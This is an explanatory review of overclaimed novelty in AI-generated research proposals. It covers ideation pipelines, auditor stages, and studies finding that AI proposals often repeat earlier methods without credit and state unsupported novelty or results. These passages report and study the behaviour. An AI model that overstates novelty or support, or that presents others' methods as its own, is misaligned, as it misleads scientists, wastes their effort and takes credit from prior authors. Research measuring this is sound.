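# Overclaimed novelty in AI-generated research ideas, and the auditor stages that check for it

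## Research-ideation systems and what counts as overclaiming

A research-ideation system is software that uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, to propose research questions, hypotheses or study plans. Some systems hand the proposal to a scientist, while others go on to write code, run experiments and draft a paper. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey the use of AI across the research process and place idea generation at its start. They point out that an idea's value is hard to observe at that stage because it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

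AI-generated research proposals tend to include claims that the idea is new or that earlier findings support it. Such a claim is an overclaim if it is stronger than the evidence available to the system. A laboratory that acts on an overclaim may spend months on a question that an older paper already settled, and the people who wrote that paper lose credit for the work.

### From a topic to a shortlist

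A person starts a run of a research-ideation system by choosing a subject. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, takes a subfield of machine learning (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal in ordinary language, and scientists can add constraints and ideas during the run (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025).

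Many systems then collect papers. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in detail for its system, CAR. A language model searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, by keyword, by similarity to a given paper, and by looking up a paper's references. The model scores the results for relevance, and CAR keeps at most 20 papers whose full text it can obtain. It extracts their problems, methods, results, claims and limitations and links them in a graph that the next stage can use. Information from outside those papers can reach the proposal only through what the model retained from its training.

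The generator, the part of the system that writes the hypothesis, produces candidates. In The AI Scientist, each candidate has a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting, and an experimental plan, and the system adds candidates one at a time to an archive. The prompt in *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the original version, instructs the model to act as an ambitious doctoral student and to rate the novelty of its own idea from 1 to 10. The first novelty score therefore comes from the generator itself, before any literature search. Once the ideas are written, the system searches the literature to discard those too close to existing work.

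The next stage is a judge, a language model that returns a score or a verdict such as "novel" or "not novel". *SciDER* (2026) treats absolute scores from such judges as noisy and poorly calibrated, so its judges rank batches of ideas on novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity, and it keeps the best from each round. Co-Scientist runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their Elo ratings, as in chess. Both methods only rank ideas against each other, so the top-ranked idea may still not be new.

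For that reason, most pipelines check ideas for novelty against the literature. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical version, in which the system searches a database and a language model decides whether any result is too close to the idea. The outcome determines which ideas receive computing time and human attention. In The AI Scientist, ideas that pass go to automated experiments, then to a written paper and an automated review. The system searches the literature again for the paper's related-work section, after the experiments have been run. In Co-Scientist, ideas that pass go to a scientist, who may test them in the laboratory.

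### Facets, claims and overclaims

The following hypothesis is an invention for illustration, and no system produced it:

> "Training a model on progressively longer texts will halve the citations it invents in long documents; no one has tried this."

A research idea can be divided into facets, which are parts that someone could check separately. For example, an idea might include a problem (models invent citations in long documents), a method (training on progressively longer texts), an expected result (half as many invented citations) and a claim to be new. There is no standard list of facets. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) divides a proposed novelty into problem framing, core mechanism, key insight and application domain, while Liu and colleagues sort contributions into problems, methodologies, resources and results.

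A claim is a single statement from a facet that can be compared with a source. One facet may yield several claims. Liu and colleagues make the comparison easier by giving each claim an attribute (the axis along which two works can differ) and a value. For the expected result above, the attribute would be the number of invented citations in long documents, and the value would be a reduction by half. If an earlier paper reported a reduction by a tenth, it would share the attribute but differ in the value, and a reader could see at once which part of the claim was still new.

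An auditor is a separate pass that checks a finished hypothesis against evidence and records what it finds, whether or not it also rejects the hypothesis. Unlike a judge, which can return just a number, an auditor must produce findings that a reader can inspect. Some checks assess an idea as a whole, others compare it with earlier papers claim by claim, and some auditors mainly record what lacks support.

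As for the overclaim, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, offer the most exact definition for the case of novelty. They read each claim twice. One reading takes the claim alone and asks how much novelty it asserts, on a scale from 0 to 4 that runs from mere repetition up to claims of priority or superiority. The other reading sets the claim beside the relevant earlier paper and asks how much novelty that evidence permits, on the same scale. The overclaim is the excess:

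excess = max(asserted level − supportable level, 0)

A proposal's total excess is the sum of the excess for each of its claims. Negative differences count as zero, so understating one claim does not offset overstating another.

Overclaims of support follow the same pattern. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a writing system with one auditor for citations and another for claims, gives two typical cases: a text presents a mechanism as confirmed when nobody measured it, or claims a result for two datasets when it was shown on only one.

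On this definition, an overclaim is a mismatch between a sentence and the evidence behind it, so "No one has tried this" is an overclaim if the system never searched, even if it later turns out that no one had. An overclaim need not spoil the study it describes, and can often be fixed by rewording the sentence without changing the experiment. Du and colleagues stress that a mechanism can be useful without being new, since replicating a finding or combining known parts can justify a research plan.

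### New, supported, true

Readers often confuse whether a hypothesis is new, whether existing knowledge supports it, and whether it is true, but the answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. The questionnaire in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asks about novelty separately from the probability of being true, and also asks about feasibility. Training on longer texts, for example, might be a new idea that fails, or one that works but that somebody else already used successfully years ago. The distinction is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Porto (2026) observes in *Beyond Correctness* that an automatically generated theorem can pass such a check and still be a known result.

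A hypothesis has support when earlier evidence makes it reasonable to expect, though it may still turn out to be false. Strong support can also leave less room for novelty. If an earlier paper had already shown that this training halves invented citations, the hypothesis would have excellent support but no novelty. A sensible new hypothesis therefore has support for its premises and at least one step that nobody has tested, and honest wording makes clear which step that is.

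The three questions can also be answered at different times. Someone with access to the literature can look into a proposal's novelty and support as soon as it exists. Finding out whether its claims are true usually requires running the experiment, so an auditor that works only from published papers can do little to assess their truth.

### Novelty as a claim of absence

Calling an idea new means claiming that no earlier publication contains it. A single earlier paper with the same idea refutes this claim, but a search that finds nothing supports it only for the literature it covered.

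*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in Quanta Magazine, recounts a real case involving problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who was working with Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333. Barreto wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved autonomously and that humans had not resolved before. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved it himself. Within two weeks the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find earlier work. That is better evidence of novelty, though a search can't prove that no earlier work exists.

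Human mathematicians make the same mistake. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke note that Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganized sources, and that people have wasted effort on ones that had already been solved.

A little arithmetic shows how much an empty search is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a precedent exists, and let *r* be the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search comes back empty, the chance that a precedent exists anyway is

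*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

With *p* at one half, the remaining chance is about 17% after a thorough search (*r* = 0.8) and 44% after a shallow one (*r* = 0.2). These figures are only illustrative, and *r* is hard to estimate in practice. Porto points out that no search method can find a work missing from its index, so *r* is sometimes zero. Reach also depends on which parts of a paper are indexed. Tian and Liang (2026) acknowledge that their system in *NoveltyScope*, which indexes only titles and abstracts, can miss an overlap that appears only in a paper's methods section.

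A literature search can decisively refute a claim of novelty but cannot decisively confirm one, and several projects have built rules around this. Tian and Liang instruct their scoring models to treat a missing refutation as an absence of negative evidence, not as evidence of novelty. Yu and colleagues leave an idea unscored when the search returns no eligible paper, rather than giving it full marks as a careless formula would. The audit protocol in *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) forbids claims of global novelty and allows only claims of novelty relative to the documents the system analyzed. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a literature agent that sensibly starts by assuming the central claim is already known and tries to prove it. If a search finds no evidence for or against a claim, the claim is unresolved.

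Tests of novelty checks get around the problem by fixing the literature in advance. They compare each idea with a reference pool, a set list of earlier papers, and count it as new if it is absent from the pool. Liu and colleagues disguise a published paper as a fresh proposal, which counts as old while the original is in the pool and as new once they remove it. Rejecting the proposal after the original is removed would be a false alarm, the rejection of an idea that is new relative to the prior work. This method gives clear right answers but does not cover papers outside the pool.

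Whether a single earlier paper refutes a novelty claim depends on how broad the claim is. In the invented example, "this" could mean training on progressively longer texts for any purpose, or doing so specifically to reduce fabricated citations. An earlier paper that used the same training schedule to improve summaries would refute the broad claim but not the narrow one.

### Novelty as judged and novelty as valid

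Nobody can test an idea when it is first proposed, so the field relies on panels of people or language models to rate it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of novelty that such ratings blur. An idea has "novelty as judged" if a panel rates it as new and interesting. It has "novelty as valid" if it turns out to be new and true after grounding (comparison with the existing record) and testing.

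An AI-generated idea can be both rated novel and valid, but the rating alone doesn't show that it is valid. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The proof used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that, Quanta Magazine reports, no one had successfully applied to the problem. Nine leading mathematicians examined the proof and commented on its correctness and importance.

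Claims of discovery are easier to check in mathematics because a proof establishes that a result is true, leaving only a literature search to check whether it is new. In most of science, both questions remain open. Ding and colleagues describe tests that partly address this by withholding recent papers from a system and scoring whether it arrives at the findings in those papers. These tests can't score a hypothesis that is really new, because they need a documented discovery to compare it with.

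### What the invented hypothesis would need

| Facet | Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Models invent citations in long documents | Published counts of invented citations at different document lengths |
| Method | Training on progressively longer texts would reduce the errors | Earlier work that ties the errors to text length, and work showing that such training improves the handling of long texts |
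| Expected result | The number of invented citations will fall by half | For support, effect sizes from similar changes in training; for truth, a trial with two models that differ only in the order of their training texts |
| Novelty claim | No one has tried this | A dated record of the databases and queries, with the closest papers and how each differs |

The method row depends on an unstated assumption that models invent citations because they lose track of long documents. They might instead invent them because they never learned the relevant literature, and longer training texts would address only the first cause. An auditor that checked only the wording would miss this assumption.

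Without the evidence in the last two rows, "will halve" and "no one has tried this" are both overclaims. A modest search could support this version: "Training a model on progressively longer texts may reduce the citations it invents in long documents; a search of two named databases on a stated date found no earlier test." Both versions propose the same experiment, but the second can be used only if someone has run the search.

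## How new the generated ideas turn out to be

The best-known evidence that language models can come up with new ideas is an experiment in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which used a model that is now several generations old. Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers to write one research idea each and had a research-ideation system write ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where each came from. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. That lead disappeared once people carried the ideas out, and some ideas from the same system matched published papers.

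### Ratings before and after the work

To make the comparison fair, Si and colleagues limited all the ideas to prompting, the wording of instructions to a language model, and used the same template for each. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style. In a small test, experts reading the rewritten ideas did no better than chance at telling human ideas from AI ones. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. A judge ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs. The AI ideas' lead in novelty held whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The researchers found no significant difference in feasibility or overall quality between the human ideas and the system's own top picks.

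The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea at around the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed little with each other. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and used one half to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. In 80 of the 298 reviews of human and AI ideas, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that the method was not new.

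In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or humans.

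| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty, where they fell by 1.05 points compared with 0.01. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was illusory, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

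The drop occurred partly because reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers who saw the results could point to small gains, missing comparisons and high costs. The AI proposals also tended to promise evaluations by native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. They made this change in six AI projects and no human ones, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out.

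The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not change what had already been published. New papers published before the second review are an unlikely cause, because they should have made the human ideas look less novel too. A more likely explanation is that the first novelty scores partly reflected how promising a proposal sounded. In the 2024 study, an idea's novelty score correlated strongly with its excitement score (0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match), and excitement scores fell sharply once reviewers could see results.

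Both experiments used one 2024 model and one narrow kind of research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, mostly small and cheap ones, in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers published in 2026. This time the AI proposals scored lower than the human papers, with 45 against 54 out of 100 for contribution and 50 against 71 for the chance of success. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did score higher than the human papers for contribution, with 64. Published papers are a tougher comparison than ideas written within ten days, since they come from projects that somebody thought worth finishing. The reviewers also guessed correctly that a proposal was AI-generated in 86% of cases, so the blinding did not work well.

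### When experts look for the source

A novelty score does not identify an earlier paper that contains the idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that each of 50 AI-generated documents was plagiarized and to find the source. The documents were 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' code, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers that the makers of The AI Scientist had showcased. The experts scored how much each document's method overlapped with earlier work.

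| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mix of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 | not applicable |
| 2 | Slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 | not applicable |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | not applicable |

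Gupta and Pruthi treated a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents, or 24% of the total. Including six more documents whose source authors they could not reach raises the figure to 36%. Another 32% overlapped partly with earlier methods, and the experts considered the remaining 32% mostly or completely new. The showcased documents did no better than the fresh ones, with five of the 14 showcased documents among the confirmed cases.

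One of the five, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how confident a language model is in its answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched its method, part by part, to a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed that the method was theirs. The blind reviewers in the 2024 study had given the proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average of 4.85 for AI ideas.

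Those reviewers were experts too, but they had a different task. Someone asked to rate an idea's novelty may rely on memory, and an unfamiliar name can make a known method look new. To find the idea's source, an expert has to work out what the "resonance graph" does and then search for papers whose methods do the same thing. In the earlier arithmetic, the instruction to find the source raises *r*, the chance that a search finds a precedent if one exists.

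The instruction also makes false accusations more likely, since an expert who is supposed to find a source may settle for a weak resemblance. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this risk. Source authors replied about 18 of the documents that experts had initially scored 4 or 5, and in six of those cases, a third, the replies lowered the score to 3 or 2. The 24% already excludes these six. Another six accusations got no reply, and if they are right equally often, the true count would be about 16 of the 50 documents. Source authors are not neutral, and may be quick to recognize their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think they probably missed some cases.

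A larger problem is that the experts did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way. Gupta and Pruthi compared AI and human work only by title, to see how varied each set was, so nobody knows how many human proposals would score 4 or 5 if experts set out to find their sources. Some surely would. In the 2024 study, one reviewer complained that a human idea differed from an existing method by only one additional step.

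An idea can be unoriginal even when its wording is not copied. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents build on each other's papers. Three plagiarism detectors found no plagiarism in the abstracts of the system's best papers, but when the researchers read the papers, they judged some of the better discoveries to be mainly small variations on existing algorithms.

### Scientists rating ideas from their own papers

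The largest study of this kind, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used raters who knew the relevant literature especially well. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background, and hypotheses. The team removed background text that gave the hypotheses away, then gave the puzzle and remaining background to 26 language models, which proposed hypotheses of their own. Each author received five of these and rated them on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing the author would be to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

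These scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis was only weakly related to how novel they rated it. A one-point rise in a hypothesis's rated probability of being true went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. Scientists choosing from a list of AI suggestions may well favor the more familiar ones, so their willingness to pursue an idea is poor evidence that it is new.

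In an earlier survey, reported in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated only how interesting they found AI ideas tailored to them. The average rating was 2.4 out of 5, though about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

The 2026 survey team also found that models rarely propose null hypotheses, meaning here predictions that something will have no effect, such as "this drug does not change blood pressure". Human authors proposed one in just 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the papers where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Access to web search did not fix this. The team suggests that the models picked up this pattern from the scientific literature, because journals seldom publish studies that find no effect. A list of AI hypotheses can therefore look varied while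 leaving out the possibility that the expected effect does not exist.

Finally, the team tested whether automated scores could replace the scientists' ratings. Three automated judges received the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists, but none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. The judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in one case and 6.67 to 4.36 in another. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so the survey has no human ratings that could support this preference.

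Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because experts disagree with each other. The team found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two conference submissions was better only 61% of the time. Off-the-shelf automated judges that compared two hypotheses picked the one the scientist considered more novel in 53% to 61% of cases, but their choices shifted when the team reworded the question. A model trained on the scientists' own ratings reached 69% for novelty in biology. Automated scoring can evidently learn something about expert taste, but off-the-shelf judges reflect little of it.

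Judges can also prefer an idea that merely reads well. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared each with a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A judge that saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this.

The survey has its own weaknesses. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the most cited scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis, however highly they rated it. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a full research-ideation system searches and revises repeatedly. An author's rating is also only a judgment of novelty, even when the author knows the field well.

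### Recombination is ordinary science

A defender of these systems could argue that overlap with earlier work is not a fault. Li and Chen cite the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity, all of which build new ideas from existing ones. They also cite Don Swanson, who proposed in 1986 that new hypotheses could come from connecting bodies of literature that do not cite each other. By that standard, a proposal that combines two or three earlier papers may be good research, and most published work would show the partial overlap that Gupta and Pruthi's experts scored as a 3.

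This objection is largely right about the ideas, but it does not justify how the documents presented them. A proposal that combines two methods can avoid overclaiming by naming both and claiming only the combination as new. The documents that Gupta and Pruthi examined did not credit the papers they overlapped with. The objection also does not apply to the seven documents that matched earlier methods step by step, because they contained little recombination.

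Models also rely on recombination far more than people do. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same material. Only 12% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues stress that synthesis can be a valid contribution. Still, when a system mostly combines existing work, claims about which part of the result is new need particular care.

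The defender also argues that people overclaim too. People do favor positive findings. In the 2026 survey team's analysis of 39 million papers, about three quarters of the abstracts in medicine and social science reported no null results. But none of these studies measured how often human and AI authors claim more novelty than the evidence allows, so they cannot show which group does it more. The 12 confirmed cases are reason enough to check AI proposals, whatever the human rate is.

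Despite these findings, AI systems can produce new results. In 2026 they proved open problems in mathematics, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists ten open problems on which OpenAI published results in August, all with proofs checked by the program Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. One of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January had already appeared in a 2012 contest to select China's mathematical olympiad team. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports figures from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. Among the results that AI produced with little human help and no known earlier work to build on, the register lists 57 for which nobody has found comparable literature and 24 for which somebody later did.

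## Why generators overstate novelty and support

A proposal may overclaim because the prompt calls for novelty, because the system has read only a handful of papers, or because the ranking favors ideas that a judge has overestimated. Researchers have tested some of these causes and only proposed others. Most of the tests provide indirect evidence, since they measured how ideas or papers scored rather than how many overclaims they contained.

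### Prompts that ask for novelty

Generators are usually prompted as if there is a new idea to find. For example, in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) prompted six language models to identify gaps in one or more papers and write exactly five research questions that would close those gaps. A model had to list at least one gap, so it could not answer that the papers left nothing worth asking.

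The generator also isn't penalized for unsupported claims at this stage. A system that improves research software can accept only the changes that raise the software's score on held-out tests. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out that research ideas have no such score. Systems therefore rely on a judge's rating, which a confident sentence may raise without adding evidence.

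A simple model shows how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose that the sentence "no one has tried this" adds *b* points to a proposal's score if nobody contradicts it, and costs *c* points if a check turns up an earlier paper. Let *q* be the chance that the check does so. On average, the sentence raises the score whenever

*b*(1 − *q*) > *cq*

With no check, *q* is zero and including the sentence always raises the expected score. If a precedent exists half the time and the search finds one in five of them, *q* is 0.1, and the penalty must be more than nine times the bonus for the sentence to lower the expected score. If the search finds four in five, the penalty need only exceed one and a half times the bonus. The generator doesn't need to calculate any of this, because a system that keeps its highest-scoring proposals will keep more of the ones that contain the sentence.

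Sinhahajari and colleagues tested how the request affects a model's ideas, but not how penalizing unsupported claims would affect them. When they removed some of the constraints from their prompt, the same model wrote noticeably broader questions, so the wording of a request does shape the ideas. To test the penalty, someone would have to run one generator with and without it and count the overclaims in each set of ideas.

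### Few papers and empty searches

A generator may also overclaim because it has seen very little of the literature. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. For 37,500 of these, the model received the titles and abstracts of eight papers chosen by one of five search strategies. For the rest, it received only the topic.

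To find out which papers mattered, Wang and colleagues left out each of the eight papers in the prompt in turn and measured how much the model's predictions for each word of a finished idea changed. They calculated separate results for the idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. The leading source for each part was the paper whose removal changed the predictions most.

In 79.3% of the ideas Wang and colleagues traced, only one or two papers led all four parts, and in 39.5% a single paper did. If the leading paper for each part were picked by chance, one or two papers would lead all four in only about 10% of ideas. Some concentration is natural because the parts of an idea belong together. Paper order also matters. Even when the papers were shuffled, the first one received 22% to 35% of the measured influence, depending on the model, while an equal share would be 12.5%.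 A proposal that appears to draw on eight papers may therefore get most of its content from one or two, and a model may rely on a paper partly because it came first.

An idea can look new when it is compared with only eight papers instead of the wider literature. Wang and colleagues had a judge score novelty from 1 to 5, once against the supplied papers and once against papers it found through a web search. For ideas from three commercial models, average scores ranged from 3.09 to 3.84 against the supplied papers and from 2.27 to 2.87 against the web results. The gap is partly due to stricter instructions for the web comparison, which did not count small changes, such as a new dataset, as novel. The judge also scored fewer ideas against the web results.

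Another of their comparisons avoids the problem of different instructions. When four models could reason at length before answering, their average novelty rose by 0.21 points against the supplied papers but fell by 0.07 against the web search, though the second figure covers only two topics. Evidently, ideas can become more novel relative to the papers in the prompt without becoming more novel relative to the literature. Supplying papers did not help much with novelty, since ideas that models wrote from the topic alone scored about as well against the web search.

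The remaining step is to treat "none found" as "none exists". *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) measured a version of this in peer reviews by people and five AI systems, covering 600 machine-learning papers. It extracts each claim a review makes about a paper's novelty, searches for earlier papers, and has a judge score how well those papers support the claim, from −2 to +2.

Claims that a paper was novel received higher support scores than claims that it was not, whoever wrote the review. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the check itself, which counts a claim of novelty as corroborated when the search finds nothing close, but requires a specific earlier paper as evidence that the work is not novel. The search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and the researchers who audited it judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of the claims. If the search also had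 a 34% chance of finding a precedent when one exists, finding nothing would lower a 50% chance that one exists only to about 40%.

A check like this rewards reviewers that call work novel most often. SEA, one of the AI reviewers, called the contribution novel in 83% of its novelty claims, compared with 62% for human reviewers, and it received the highest score for novelty assessment. The size of its lead is uncertain because fewer than half of the statements that PRISM extracted as novelty claims were novelty claims. PRISM covers reviews of finished papers, not generated proposals, but the same asymmetry affects any pipeline that passes an idea because its search found nothing.

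### The best of many ideas

Selection can produce overclaims even if the judge is fair. Suppose that each idea's score has two parts:

score = true value + error

Suppose also that true value and error vary independently from idea to idea, each along a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that the error averages zero. The variance of the score is then 2, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top idea scores on average about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 points above the mean. True value and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average error accounts for half of that lead, or about 1.77 points.

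| Ideas generated | Winner's score above the mean | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner is still a good choice, since its true value averages 1.77 points above that of an idea picked at random. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* reports such a gain for hypotheses that could be checked exactly. But the winner's score makes it look twice as far above average as it is. Generating more ideas improves the winner but also increases this exaggeration.

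A noisier judge makes this worse. In general, the share of the winner's lead that is error equals 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values. In the example above, ρ is about 0.71. In the 2026 survey of thousands of scientists, no automated judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. If the scientists' ratings were the true values, at least 88% of the winner's lead would be error. The scientists' ratings are also noisy, so the real share is probably lower. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share.

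This effect follows from arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show how much selection adds to overclaiming in a working system. The AI ideas' scores fell after people carried out the ideas, which resembles the effect but isn't a clean test of it, because a language model had ranked the ideas while human reviewers gave the scores that later fell. Selection would explain the fall only if the model and the reviewers made similar mistakes, such as overrating proposals that sound promising.

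### Judges that reward the look of novelty

The calculation assumed that the judge's errors average out to zero. If a judge consistently overrates one kind of idea, collecting more scores will not remove that bias. Sinhahajari and colleagues looked for such a bias with RQ-Bench, a collection of 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers published between January 2025 and April 2026.

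To build it, they used language models to identify the earlier work that influenced each paper and the gaps the paper was meant to fill, and to reconstruct its research questions from these. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed that the source papers addressed all of them. Six models then read the earlier work and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, whether it addressed a gap, and non-obviousness (whether it went beyond the standard next experiment).

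The judges gave the best of GPT-5.5's five questions an average of 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the authors' question. Both judges placed a GPT-5.5 question above the authors' on non-obviousness in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side.

Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' question in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. They used the same definition of non-obviousness as the judges.

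| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Part of the contrast comes from the design. Each judge had five chances to score a GPT-5.5 question above the paper's own question. If all six questions were equally good and the judge never gave ties, one of the five would rank first five times out of six (83%) by chance. Gemini's 82% is therefore not proof of a bias toward machine-written questions. The experts' results do not have this problem because they compared only one generated question with the paper's own. They show that the best of five generated questions was usually more obvious than the paper's.

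The experts and the judges agreed in only 22% to 40% of cases, while the two experts agreed with each other in 60%. Given how often each evaluator chose each side, an expert and a judge would have agreed by chance in 19% to 36% of cases, and the two experts in about 50%. The judges' verdicts therefore carried almost no information about the experts' verdicts. The experts' verdicts did not predict each other very well either, and 50 cases are too few to determine how far apart the two groups are.

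The experts complained that many of the generated questions were phrased as research gaps but stayed too close to the source paper. One case started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.5 generated a question about how to change the program to handle a particular shogi rule. Human researchers had asked how to use AlphaZero's kind of search when training language models to reason. Both experts preferred the researchers' question, but both judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

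Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the judges score this narrowness, from 0 for a question about a broader problem to 3 for one that only examines or adjusts the source paper's own work. The authors' questions averaged 0.47. Even the broadest of each model's five questions averaged between 0.90 and 1.46, depending on the model. Using the broadest of five favored the models, so this result is more reliable than the judges' novelty scores. It also shows that the judges could detect narrowness when prompted to look for it, although they did not mark questions down for it when scoring novelty.

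Embedding similarity, a common automated measure, did not detect the difference. It converts texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so texts on similar subjects score high. The authors' questions scored higher than the generated ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the generated questions were simply closer to their sources. On one embedding model, with a single source paper, the authors' questions scored 0.61 and the generated questions scored 0.55 to 0.60. A system that filtered out ideas for being too similar to their sources would have removed the authors' questions first.

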